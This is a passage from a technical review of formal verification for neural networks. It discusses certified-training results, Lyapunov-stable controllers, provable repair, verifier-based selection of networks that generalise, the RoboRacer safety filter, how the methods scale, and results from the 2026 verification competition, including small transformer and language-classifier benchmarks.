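CT-BaB keeps its advantage on the quadrotor, where its mean region is 19 times larger than the baseline's. On path tracking, the order reverses and the baseline is ahead. CT-BaB's path-tracking runs varied widely, with standard deviations of 8.9 and 6.5, so the weak-steering difference could easily be due to chance.

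CT-BaB also succeeded less often, in 25 of its 35 runs over these seven systems, compared with 30 for the baseline. The mean volumes appear to cover only successful runs, since the single successful CT-BaB run on the cart and pole has a volume but no spread. Counting each failure as a volume of zero would reduce the means for the weak-motor pendulum to about 130 for the baseline and 123 for CT-BaB.

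Results from a single run can therefore be misleading. For the strong-motor pendulum, the baseline's published volume was 239, but its mean in the rerun was 71. CT-BaB's region is twice as large as the published figure and seven times as large as the rerun mean.

### Better counterexamples

The two-stage method has the largest regions of attraction in the table, and it trains without a verifier's bounds. Its first stage draws states from inside and outside the current estimate of the region. It also simulates the system and enlarges the training box to include the states that successful trajectories pass through. The second stage removes counterexamples in the usual way.

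Much of the gain must come from the growing box. CT-BaB's pendulum box has an area of 576, so no method confined to it could prove a region of 2,946.5. The two-stage method also treats time as continuous, while the other two use discrete steps. Its results show that a method can achieve large regions without training on bounds, but they aren't a comparison of bounds and counterexamples under equal conditions.

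Counterexamples alone were not enough, even with a growing box. When Li and colleagues left out the first stage, every run on the cart-pole and the quadrotor failed. They explain that without a good starting point, training can't easily remove the counterexamples, so they accumulate. With only the first stage, all the sampled trajectories reached the target, but a search still found violations of the Lyapunov condition. So counterexamples worked for fixing the remaining violations in a controller that already mostly worked.

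The final proofs were slow for the larger systems. The proof for the cart and pole took 76,443 seconds, or about 21 hours, whereas CT-BaB's took 68 seconds starting from the whole box. The gap could mean that training on points leaves networks hard to verify, but it could also come from the two-stage region, which was more than 200 times larger, and from the continuous-time condition, which multiplies derivatives together and is hard to bound tightly with α,β-CROWN. For the quadrotor, the verifier spent 58 hours proving only that the system never leaves one particular set of states.

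When Clement and colleagues drew counterexamples from whole regions, most final proofs were faster than with a gradient search, although the training signal was still a set of points. Better coverage may therefore improve verification time as well as region size, and so narrow the gap with CT-BaB. But the experiment did not include a bound-trained network, so we cannot tell how much of CT-BaB's advantage would remain.

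*Hyperlyve* (2026) uses an exact verifier for ReLU networks that returns a representative set of counterexamples from across the domain, whereas many earlier verifiers returned one at a time. Training then moves from each counterexample to the worst violation nearby. Because the verifier is exact, the training set contains no spurious violations, which are a usual drawback of learning from a verifier. However, the final network still has to be small enough to verify exactly.

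### An experiment that would decide the question

A decisive comparison would change only the training signal. It could start from CT-BaB's code and train the same controller and Lyapunov function in four ways:

1. on counterexamples from a gradient search;
2. on counterexamples drawn from boxes that probably contain violations;
3. on bounds over regions, without the point term;
4. on bounds and points together, as CT-BaB does now.

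All four would use the same starting weights, box, required rate of decrease and term for enlarging the region of attraction. Each would get the same number of tuning runs, and tuning time would count towards its budget.

The researchers would stop training at fixed times, such as after 10 minutes, an hour and ten hours, and give α,β-CROWN the same time limit for each network. They would then plot the volume of the largest region of attraction it can prove against the total time spent. The proved share of the box would be a poor substitute for volume, because training can raise it by shrinking the region of attraction. A proof at one threshold ρ also holds at every lower threshold, so repeatedly halving the search range finds the largest provable ρ efficiently. Runs without a proof would count as zero volume.

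Two tests could separate the effect of the list of regions from the effect of training on bounds. In the first, the verifier would start every proof from the whole box. In the second, it would receive a list for each network, including those trained on counterexamples. A program could create the lists for those networks by applying CT-BaB's splitting rule after training, with the weights frozen, and the time this takes would be added to the total. If proofs for the networks trained on counterexamples then became as fast as CT-BaB's, the speed-up would come from having a list, and engineers could get it without training on bounds.

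Path tracking and the quadrotor with output feedback would be good systems to start with. On path tracking, the published comparison and the rerun differ on which method proves more. CT-BaB's largest advantage in volume is on the quadrotor, which the rerun didn't include. Each method would need at least five random starts, and probably more, because CT-BaB failed on two of its five path-tracking runs with strong steering.

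## What carries over beyond the proved regions

A network uses the same weights for every input, so training on a verifier's results also changes its behaviour where no proof exists. Engineers may want to know whether the network is correct in any parts of the specified region that the verifier left unproved, and on new inputs from the same source as the training data, such as more photographs of the same ten classes. They may also want to know whether it meets requirements that nobody specified, or can steer a machine that doesn't move exactly as the equations in the proof assume. A short calculation can sometimes extend a proof slightly past its region. The evidence for new inputs is statistical, and the evidence for other requirements and real machines comes from experiments.

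### Past the edge of a proved region

On its own, a proof gives no information about inputs outside its region. Take the earlier network with one more ReLU:

f(x) = relu(x) − x + 1000·relu(x − 1).

For x between 0 and 1, the new ReLU outputs 0, so f is still 0 and linear bounds still prove that it is at most 0.6. But at x = 1.01, f is 10. The proof on [0, 1] would hold with any other number in place of the 1000, so it doesn't limit the slope of f for x > 1.

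Two further facts can extend the guarantee. Let g be a violation function, at most 0 wherever the specification holds. Suppose the verifier proves that g is at most −m throughout the region, where m is the margin. Suppose also that g has a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast it can change, so that

|g(x) − g(z)| ≤ L · (distance from x to z)

for any two inputs x and z. If z lies outside the region at a distance d from its nearest point x, then g(z) ≤ g(x) + Ld ≤ −m + Ld. This is at most 0 as long as d is at most m/L. With a margin of 0.4 and a Lipschitz constant of 20, the guarantee therefore extends 0.02 beyond the region.

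In the example, the margin is 0.6 and L is 1000, so the guarantee extends by 0.0006. This is exact on the right, where f reaches 0.6 at x = 1.0006. On the left, the specification holds as far as x = −0.6, a thousand times further than guaranteed, because L has to allow for the steepest slope anywhere, even if the network is much flatter near that edge.

The value of L also has to be proved. Slopes measured inside the region aren't enough, since every slope of f on [0, 1] is 0. Multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a distance gives a sound value, but often one that is far too high. For ten layers that can each double a distance, the product is 1,024, even if no input makes them all do so at once. A margin of 0.4 then extends the guarantee by only about 0.0004. If the aim is only to cover a slightly larger box, running the verifier on that box is usually better.

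The training losses differ in how much margin they create. ART's loss requires none, and CT-BaB's requires only 0.0001, which extends a guarantee by 0.000005 if the Lipschitz constant L is 20. CT-BaB gets no margin inside the region of attraction. The verified loss for image classifiers keeps widening the margin after the proof succeeds. If the bound on a score difference is −3 and its Lipschitz constant is 300, the guarantee extends 0.01 beyond the box, or about 2.5 of a pixel's 255 brightness steps.

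### Parts of the region that the verifier left unproved

The same calculation can close narrow gaps in a proof. If L is 20 and the verifier has proved a margin of 0.4 on both sides of an unproved strip up to 0.04 wide, the specification also holds across the strip. Wider gaps need either a stronger verifier or a search for violations.

The property being verified often holds even where it has not been proved. After CT-BaB's training, α,β-CROWN proved every region that the training bounds had left open. For image classifiers, Kaulen and colleagues provide a way to estimate how many unproved examples are real failures. They retrained CIFAR-10 networks with published settings and checked them with CROWN. They also recorded the share of test examples for which a search found no misclassified input, which is an upper limit on the share any verifier could certify.

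| Radius | Method | Certified by CROWN | Withstood the search | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Interval training | 53.21% | 57.50% | 4.29% |
| 2/255 | SABR | 46.29% | 64.06% | 17.77% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 50.09% | 68.76% | 18.67% |
| 8/255 | Interval training | 33.63% | 36.93% | 3.30% |
| 8/255 | SABR | 34.47% | 38.77% | 4.30% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 32.33% | 38.06% | 5.73% |

At 2/255, the smaller radius, CROWN left almost 18% of the examples undecided for SABR. Most of these are probably robust, because branch and bound certified 62.84% of the examples for the original SABR network, which had the same settings. The interval-trained network had the most CROWN proofs at this radius and few undecided examples, but it withstood the search least often. It misclassified more than 42% of the examples, either before the search or on an input the search found.

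The share of examples that the verifier could not prove is a poor estimate of how often a network is wrong, though some of the undecided examples may be violations that the search missed.

### New inputs from the same source

For a controller, the proved region can include every state the machine will reach. But proofs for a set of test photographs almost never cover a new photograph. Each proof covers only a box of radius 2/255 around one test photograph, and two photographs almost always differ by more than two brightness steps in at least one of their 3,072 colour values.

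An engineer could run the verifier on that photograph too. It might prove that the network gives the same answer throughout the surrounding box, but it couldn't prove that the answer is right, because the photograph has no label.

What does carry over is a statistical estimate. Each test example either counts towards certified accuracy or doesn't, so certified accuracy works like the result of an opinion poll. It estimates the probability that the network will classify a new photograph correctly and provably so under every allowed perturbation. If the true share is p and the test set has n examples, the standard error of the estimate is

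√(p(1 − p)/n).

For a share of 60% measured on 10,000 pictures, the size of CIFAR-10's test set, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/10,000), or about 0.5 percentage points, so the true share probably lies between 59% and 61%. This uncertainty comes from applying the test result to new pictures, since the individual proofs are certain.

This calculation assumes that the test pictures are independent random draws from the same source as the new ones. It also describes a single trained network rather than the training method. Kaulen and colleagues trained each of their selected configurations with three random seeds, and the results had standard deviations of up to 0.5 points. Combining the two sources of error gives about 0.7 points for a method's result from a single run, which is another reason not to rank the methods by certified accuracy at 8/255.

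If new pictures come from a different source, such as another kind of camera, the standard error no longer applies. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBench*, suggest that certified training could improve performance on such data. This is a reason to test certified networks on it, though they may not do better.

### When the test set also chooses the network

The estimate also requires that nobody used the test pictures to choose the network. Suppose 300 configurations all have a true certified accuracy of 60%, and their measured values vary independently with a standard error of 0.5 points. The best would then score about 61.4% by luck. The inflation is usually smaller in a real search, because the networks are tested on the same pictures and so their errors are correlated, but the highest score still tends to be too high.

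The usual remedy is to choose the configuration using a validation set held out from the training data, and to use the test set only at the end. Kaulen and colleagues describe tuning on the test set as "clearly problematic" but seemingly common, and did it in their main study to make their results comparable with earlier ones. The CTRAIN tutorial on tuning for MNIST also uses the test set as the search's validation set.

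Kaulen and colleagues measured the effect of tuning on the test set by repeating their search on CIFAR-10 with a random 20% of the training set as validation data. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the resulting networks as before. At a radius of 2/255, every method's trade-off curve between clean and certified accuracy was worse than the curve from tuning on the test set. At 8/255, the curves were almost always worse. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that previous evaluations substantially overestimated how well these methods perform on new data.

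The direction of this result is unsurprising, because a search that selects networks by test accuracy will nearly always find higher test accuracies than a search that selects them some other way. The size of the gap between the curves is therefore more informative than its direction.

Some of the gap may also come from having less training data. Holding out 20% leaves 40,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and, for the same number of passes through the data, about a fifth fewer weight updates. The description of the experiment doesn't mention retraining the selected configurations on all 50,000 images. RWTH Aachen University's *CTRAIN*, the software library behind the study, includes an example of the same kind of search. The example trains on the reduced set and tests the best saved network without retraining it. It comes from a later version of the library than the one used in the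 study, so it makes the explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it.

Two additional runs would separate the effects. Retraining each validation-tuned configuration on all 50,000 pictures would show how much the missing data lowered accuracy. Running the test-tuned search on the 40,000 pictures used in the validation-tuned search would show how much of the gap remains.

The main search also trained each configuration only once, so it could select one that did well by luck. After retraining with three seeds, some of the selected configurations beat others on both clean and certified accuracy, although none had done so in the original search. Choosing the configuration on a validation set doesn't prevent lucky selections, but it allows the test set to provide an unbiased estimate of the chosen network's accuracy.

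### Repairs that affect other inputs

Research on network repair directly studies what happens outside a specification. Repair changes a trained network's weights to remove known mistakes. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) want a repair to correct every specified input, generalise by improving outputs on similar faulty inputs, and leave outputs on dissimilar inputs unchanged. Drawdown is the loss of correct behaviour that the network had before the repair.

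By this definition, the nine aircraft networks that ART retrained although they were already safe suffered a drawdown of almost four points.

Repair is difficult because changing a weight in a ReLU network alters the slope of the output and can also change which ReLUs pass their input through. Sotoudeh and Thakur separate these effects by keeping two copies of the network. One keeps its original weights and determines which ReLUs are active. The other computes the output using those same active ReLUs, and repair changes only this copy's weights.

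For any fixed input, the output is now a linear function of the changes to any one layer. A linear program (an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints) can therefore find the smallest change to that layer that corrects all the specified points. The size of a change can be measured as either the total change across the layer's weights or the largest change to any single weight.

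The same method can repair a piecewise-linear network on infinitely many inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur divide the specified region into pieces on which the network is linear, then repair the network at the corners of those pieces. If the outputs at the corners of a piece satisfy a set of linear conditions, so do the outputs everywhere else in it. In one of their examples, a digit classifier correctly classifies 96.5% of clear pictures but only 20% of foggy ones. A repair can cover every picture on the straight line from a clear digit to its foggy version.

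A small example shows how such a repair affects other inputs. The network takes one input x and outputs −x when x is between 0 and 1, and −1 when x is between 1 and 2. The specification requires an output between −1 and −0.8 at x = 0.5, and between −0.2 and 0 at x = 1.5. The network outputs −0.5 and −1 at these points, so it fails both requirements.

Solving the linear program for the smallest total change to the first layer gives an output of −1.6x on the first piece and about 0.53x − 1 on the second. The outputs at the two specified points become −0.8 and −0.2, as required, but the output also changes at every other positive input up to 2. At x = 0.9, for example, it goes from −0.9 to −1.44. Inputs between −1 and 0 keep their old outputs because they activate a different ReLU, whose weight did not change.

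The specification doesn't give the correct output at 0.9, which determines whether the change there is generalisation or drawdown. The linear program minimises the change in the weights, not the change in behaviour. The repaired output also jumps at x = 1, from −1.6 to about −0.47. A function with a jump has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the margin argument can't extend a guarantee across that point.

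Sotoudeh and Thakur report that their repairs improved similar faulty inputs without significant drawdown. They compared the repairs with fine-tuning, which continues ordinary training on a small set of faulty inputs and does not ensure that the changes to the network are minimal. Their results are evidence that a repair can have useful effects beyond its specification, but its guarantee covers only the specified points or regions.

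### Choosing networks that generalise

A verifier can also help with new inputs without changing any weights. Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, train several networks on the same task and use a verifier to decide which to keep. They hypothesize that good networks resemble one another, while bad ones fail in different ways. Networks that agree over a whole domain, including inputs unlike the training data, should therefore work well there.

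1. Train several networks that differ only in their random seeds, and keep those that perform well on familiar inputs.
2. For each pair, use the verifier to find how far apart their outputs can be anywhere in the new domain.
3. Give each network a disagreement score, the average of these largest differences between it and the others.
4. Remove the quarter with the highest scores and recompute the scores among the rest. Repeat until the scores are nearly equal.

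For step 2, the researchers join two networks into one that sends the same input to both. They use the verifier to check whether any input makes the outputs differ by at least a chosen amount, and repeat the check with different amounts, halving the search range each time, to narrow down the largest possible difference.

The experiments covered four tasks. One uses Aurora, a neural network that decides how fast a computer should send data over the internet. In another, the addition task, a network receives ten numbers and has to learn to add the first two and ignore the rest.

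| Task | Training conditions | New conditions | Poor networks | Good networks | Networks kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Short platform | Longer, shifted platform | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| Mountain Car | Nearby goal, low starting speed | More distant goal, car starts by moving away from it | 4 | 12 | 5 |
| Aurora | Starts at 0.3 to 1.5 times the link's capacity | Starts at up to 8 times its capacity | 9 | 7 | 3 |
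| Addition | Numbers from −10 to 10 | Numbers from −1,000 to 1,000 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Every network the method kept was good. Picking the same number at random would have given all good networks about 2% of the time on Cartpole, 18% on Mountain Car, 6% on Aurora and 8% on addition. The chance of random picks being all good on all four tasks is about 1 in 60,000. The addition task was somewhat easier than it might appear, because the researchers used only the five best and five worst of 50 networks.

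The method also discarded good networks, including seven on Mountain Car, so a high disagreement score doesn't prove that a network is bad. Losing good networks matters little to someone who needs only one controller.

In an earlier version of the work, *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* (2023), Amir and colleagues tested whether the verifier was necessary by replacing it with repeated gradient searches for inputs on which two networks disagree. These searches often underestimated the largest disagreement, which distorted the scores. In most cases, the modified method selected poorly generalising networks that the original method had removed. Cersyve's final proof can still reveal a violation missed in training, but this selection method has no later check to correct a misleading score.

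The verifier proves only how much the networks can disagree, not that their shared answer is correct. Networks trained on the same data could make the same mistakes. The CTBench study found that certified image classifiers share many mistakes. Agreement may therefore be less useful for choosing among networks that have all gone through certified training, though Amir and colleagues did not test such networks.

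### From a verified model to a driving car

Clement and colleagues tested whether a proof about a simplified system helps control a more realistic one. They used their RoboRacer certificate as a safety filter, a program that checks each steering command before the car executes it. The filter computes the next state and keeps the command if the certificate network V gives that state a value of at most 0. Otherwise, a backup controller steers towards the middle of the available corridor.

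The certificate shows that, in the model, the backup controller keeps the car in the certified region, so a car in the region always has a safe alternative to the ordinary command. The filter accepts the ordinary command only after checking that the next state is in the region. By induction, a car that starts in the region never leaves it, provided that it moves exactly as the model predicts.

The verified model has four variables: the car's sideways distance from the path, its angle to the path, and the free space on its left and right. It assumes small angles and constant free space, but on a real track the free space changes when the car approaches an obstacle. The model also has no variable for speed, so the proof doesn't cover braking.

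The margin argument can allow for some errors in the model. Suppose V has a Lipschitz constant of 20 and the true next state is never more than 0.02 from the predicted one. Proving that V is at most −0.4 at every predicted next state would then guarantee that it is at most 0 at the true one. Clement and colleagues suggest such a margin to cover errors in the neural network used in place of the system's equations. Covering the physical car as well would require a reliable limit on how far its behavior can depart from those equations.

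The researchers first tested the filter in Isaac Sim, a physics simulator. The simulated car had a steering delay of 0.11 seconds, and they disturbed its measurements of direction and free space. To allow for the delay, the filter predicted the car's state when the next command would take effect. The system braked if the predicted state was outside the certified region or the car exceeded its operating limits. The researchers ran each controller five times with randomly placed obstacles.

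| Controller | Runs with a collision | Mean smallest distance to an obstacle* |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary controller | 5 of 5 | −0.067 m |
| Backup controller | 4 of 5 | −0.041 m |
| Ordinary controller with safety filter | 0 of 5 | 0.679 m |

*Negative values indicate a collision.

The proof rules out collisions for a car that starts in the certified region and follows the model. The backup controller still had four collisions, so in each of those runs the car must have started outside the region or departed from the model. The simulation therefore tested the system outside the proof's assumptions, and its results don't follow from the proof.

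It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the certificate. The filter intervened 58% of the time on average, and the complete system could brake as well as steer. Running the ordinary and backup controllers with the same emergency braking, but without the certificate, would help show how much the certificate contributed. Five runs are too few to establish a low collision rate. Even if the filtered car had a 45% chance of colliding on each run, it would complete five runs without a collision about one time in twenty.

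Clement and colleagues then used the same certificate on the physical RoboRacer car, on a track it had not encountered before. They report one run without obstacles, in which the car stayed close to its planned path, and one in which it avoided six obstacles and returned towards the path. These runs show that the filter can work with real sensors and steering. They include no comparison with the unfiltered car on that track, so the evidence that the filter prevents collisions comes mainly from the simulator.

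## How far the methods scale

The RoboRacer certificate covers four numbers, and the other controllers that researchers have trained on a verifier's results involve at most a handful more. An image classifier has thousands of inputs and often millions of weights. Whether the methods can scale to such networks depends on how fast the computation needed for a proof grows, which varies with whether the verifier splits inputs or ReLUs.

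### Splitting inputs

Halving the range of each of a network's n inputs once splits one region into 2ⁿ. That gives 4 regions for the pendulum's two inputs, 32 for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, and 2³⁰⁷², a 925-digit number, for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 picture.

ART and CT-BaB avoid most of these regions by choosing which ones to cut and splitting each across one input at a time. How much this saves depends on how many inputs affect the bound. Interval propagation needed at least a million pieces to prove a limit of 0.6 for the earlier network that adds up relu(x) − x over six inputs. With n inputs and a limit of 0.1n, any splitting rule needs at least 10ⁿ pieces, because a provable piece fills at most 10⁻ⁿ of the box.

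If only three inputs enter the sum and the limit is 0.3, then 1,000 pieces are enough, however many other inputs the network has. An adaptive rule can cut only those three inputs, while a uniform grid would cut them all. With adaptive splitting, the work still grows exponentially, but with the number of inputs that matter rather than the total number. Even with CT-BaB's cuts, the final verifier examined about 18 times as many pieces for the quadrotor with eight inputs as for the one with six.

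A specification about images can have few inputs if a network generates the images. In one benchmark from the 2026 verification competition, a generator network turns five numbers into a camera image of a vehicle ahead. One number sets the distance and the other four control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the specification requires the estimate to be close to the true distance. The verifier can treat the two networks as one and split only the five numbers, although the networks have up to 68 million parameters (weights and constants). Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 instances, found counterexamples for 12 and left one undecided. These proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, and a real camera may record others.

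### Splitting on ReLUs

For a box around a photograph, verifiers usually split on ReLUs instead. A ReLU needs a split only if the bounds allow its input to take either sign. With m such ReLUs, there are up to 2ᵐ combinations of signs, whatever the number of pixels. The 300 ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network could give about 10⁹⁰ combinations. In a small box, however, many of these inputs keep the same sign, and the verifier can stop once a few splits have made the bound tight enough. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, splits inputs for smaller networks and ReLUs for larger ones. CORA splits both at once.

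Two networks that compute the same function can have different numbers of undecided ReLUs. For x between −1 and 1, relu(x + 2) − x equals 2. The ReLU's input is always positive, so linear bounds prove that the output is at most 2. The network relu(x) − relu(−x) + 2 − x computes the same function, but both ReLUs are undecided because their inputs can take either sign. Linear bounds prove only that its output is at most 2.5 until the verifier considers positive and negative x separately.

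The program Relusplitter creates difficult test problems by rewriting a network so that more ReLUs are undecided while its outputs stay the same. On a benchmark that mixes original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN proved 96 specifications, while SuperSimple, which does not branch, proved 28. Training can instead reduce the number of undecided ReLUs, as Cersyve does by penalizing a network for activating different ReLUs in neighbouring states.

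### What the hardness results mean

Deciding whether a ReLU network meets a specification is NP-complete, as Kaulen and colleagues note. Anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample, but every known method for finding one, or proving that none exists, takes exponential time in the worst case. A method that was always fast would also quickly solve a large family of other problems that have no known fast method.

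One of those problems is deciding whether a logical formula can be true. The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark turns such formulas into networks with one hidden layer. In one possible encoding, 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The clause "A or not B or C" becomes relu(b − a − c), which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The expression relu(x) − relu(2x − 1) is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so the specification can use it to exclude values such as 0.5. The network then has a counterexample exactly when some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause.

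Many of these problems are manageable in practice. Four tools decided all 100 benchmark formulas, which have up to 100 variables, within a time limit of about 100 seconds each.

The NP-completeness of verification is a worst-case result, and training can produce a network that is easier to verify. An engineer needs only one accurate network that the verifier can handle.

Measuring exactly how much of a region violates a specification is harder still. Clement and colleagues approximate the violating set because computing it exactly is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a formula, whereas NP-completeness concerns finding one. Even a small network can have exponentially many combinations of active ReLUs, each with its own piece of the violating set. The exact violating volume is hard to compute for the same reason, so it would be impractical as a training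 loss.

### What the 2026 competition shows

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on nine benchmarks. Time limits are averages per instance, calculated from each benchmark's total time budget and rounded.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor stability | 275 | 6 | 30 s | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Cersyve safety certificates | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 90 s | 6 | 6 | 0 |
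| Power-grid predictions | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 10 min | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Databases and video streaming | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 2 min | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Tiny ImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Binarised traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 8 min | 0 | 36 | 9 |
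| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved every specification for VGG16, the largest network, but left more than a third undecided for vision transformers about 1,800 times smaller. VGG16 had only 18 specifications, ranging from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. A one-pixel change can leave most of the network's intermediate values almost fixed, so proofs about such changes do not show that the network resists larger changes across the whole picture.

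The quadrotor networks, trained with CT-BaB's technique, are the smallest in the table, but only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, the competition's runner-up, proved any of their specifications. Each specification covers only a ring of states between two values of the Lyapunov function, and a ReLU network replaces the exact equations of motion.

No tool proved any of the 45 traffic-sign specifications, but the networks violate 36 of them. These networks round values to −1 or 1, a step whose derivative is zero almost everywhere. Training them on a bound would need a substitute for that derivative.

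The figures for the CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet classifiers are not certified accuracies, because the designers left out most pictures on which a simple verifier could prove robustness. The remaining instances show where harder proofs succeed or fail, but not how often the networks are robust on ordinary test pictures.

### Hours of verification

Certified training makes proofs easier, but the most accurate networks still need a lot of verification. For the six MTL-IBP networks behind the competition benchmark described earlier, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 specifications undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

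These undecided cases can obscure which network is more robust. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, the standard network had a certified accuracy of 66.04%, with 6.58% of test examples undecided. A wider version had a certified accuracy of 60.28%, with 14.33% undecided. The true robust accuracy is therefore between 66.04% and 72.62% for the standard network and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wider one, so the wider network could be more robust even though fewer examples were certified for it.

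Kaulen and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN for 1,311 hours on the MTL-IBP networks and 1,585 hours on the SABR networks to compute the trade-off curves for the same dataset and radius, using one data-centre graphics processor per experiment. Verification took about 47 seconds per picture for MTL-IBP. Training all the candidate networks and searching for good settings took less time, at 237 hours for MTL-IBP and 227 for SABR. Networks from interval training needed only about 7 seconds of verification per picture but had lower clean and certified accuracy.

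Cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per picture reduced the totals to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and 227 for SABR. About 84% of the original MTL-IBP time had therefore gone to pictures still undecided after 100 seconds. According to the main text, the shorter limit preserved the final trade-off curves and cut the time by more than a factor of ten, but the reported hours fell by a factor of six or seven.

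In the appendix's more cautious account of the curves, the shorter limit recovers most of the best configurations, and longer limits still raise certified accuracy, in most cases without changing the curves much. A short limit is therefore good enough for choosing training settings, but the verifier can prove more about the chosen networks with a longer one. On Tiny ImageNet, a close approximation needed about 250 seconds per picture, which cut SABR's total time from 888 to 445 hours.

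Larger networks do not necessarily take much longer to verify. Kaulen and colleagues also compared a narrow network with one that had four times as many filters (units that detect patterns in a picture) in each convolutional layer. With a 300-second limit, the average verification time per picture rose by 50% to 90% for SABR, CROWN-IBP and interval training, and fell slightly for MTL-IBP. These averages come from different selected configurations and exclude any time the hardest cases would have needed beyond the limit. They show that verification can stay practical as a network gets wider, but not that width has little effect on difficulty.

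### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, pose an additional problem. Their attention step multiplies intermediate values together and uses softmax, a function that turns scores into positive shares adding up to 1. A ReLU becomes exactly linear once the sign of its input is fixed, but a product stays nonlinear when the ranges of its inputs are split. If two numbers each vary over an interval of width w, even the tightest flat-sided shape around their product leaves a gap of up to w²/2. Halving both intervals reduces the maximum gap to a quarter of its size but never removes it, and errors from many such products can build up across the layers.

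The two vision transformers in the competition are much smaller than practical ones. They have two and three layers, and their designers simplified a standard step to make verification easier. The specification allows each colour value in a CIFAR-10 picture to change by up to 1/255. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. But the designers had removed most instances with known violations, so a tool that wrongly claims a proof could go undetected on this benchmark. The organisers counted ten of ACT's results on other benchmarks as incorrect or lacking a counterexample.

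One of the two transformers is a small example of certified training. Its loss combined adversarial training with an interval bound, which had a weight of only 0.01. The other used adversarial training alone. The published results do not report the two networks separately, and the networks also differ in depth and training radius, so the benchmark doesn't show whether training on the bound helped. The software library that supplies α,β-CROWN's bounds also supports transformers and runs inside standard training software, so researchers can already train transformers on such bounds. It is harder to make the bounds tight enough without losing too much accuracy.

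*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) tightens transformer verification by optimising the softmax exactly, and *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) does so by refinement. *WARP* (2026) makes guaranteed repairs to weights in the inner layers of language transformers. Like Sotoudeh and Thakur's method, it aims to correct an existing network rather than train a new one.

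The competition's evidence for language comes from a much smaller network. In the safeNLP benchmark, the language model Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that the benchmark reduces to 30. A classifier with about 4,000 parameters then assigns the sentence to one of two classes. In one dataset, the task is to detect when a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. A second dataset concerns medical questions.

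To create a specification, the designers altered characters and words in a sentence and used another language model to rephrase it. They took the smallest box containing the embeddings of these variants and required the classifier to give the right answer throughout the box. They had already trained the classifiers on adversarial points inside such boxes. With a limit of 20 seconds per specification, α,β-CROWN proved 418 of the 1,080 specifications and found counterexamples for the other 662.

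The verifier doesn't analyse Sentence-BERT. A new rephrasing can have an embedding outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply, and a counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any real sentence. The 662 violations are real errors by the small classifier, but they don't show that 662 sentences have a harmful rephrasing.

### Larger networks or wider guarantees

Advocates of certified training argue that engineers should design networks for verification instead of expecting a verifier to handle whatever ordinary training produces. Kaulen and colleagues want the field to focus on networks that are quick to verify rather than on longer time limits. The large difference in verification time between interval training and SABR supports this approach, but the networks that were faster to verify were less accurate.

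A sceptic can accept these results and still object that the proofs cover little of what people want from a network. The VGG16 proofs cover small changes to individual pictures but not whether the network recognises an object in a new setting. For a language model, "gives safe medical advice" is much harder to write as conditions on numbers than "assigns every point in this box to the same class", and faster verification does not solve that problem.

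But some useful requirements fit the format. The specifications for the database and video-streaming networks limit prediction errors or require a larger input to produce a larger output. α,β-CROWN proved all 194, including some for networks with millions of parameters, although the designers had simplified the original systems to suit the verifiers. The competition's new specification language also allows conditions that relate several inputs or networks to one another. In a new set of 50 monotonicity tests on ACAS Xu networks, five tools found violations, four of them in every test.

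The safeNLP designers suggest a more limited use for verification in language systems, in which a verified classifier screens inputs before they reach a larger model. Current verifiers can handle a classifier this small, and engineers could train it on the verifiers' results. The guarantee would cover the classifier's decisions on the specified boxes of embeddings, but not the larger model's answers to the inputs it lets through.
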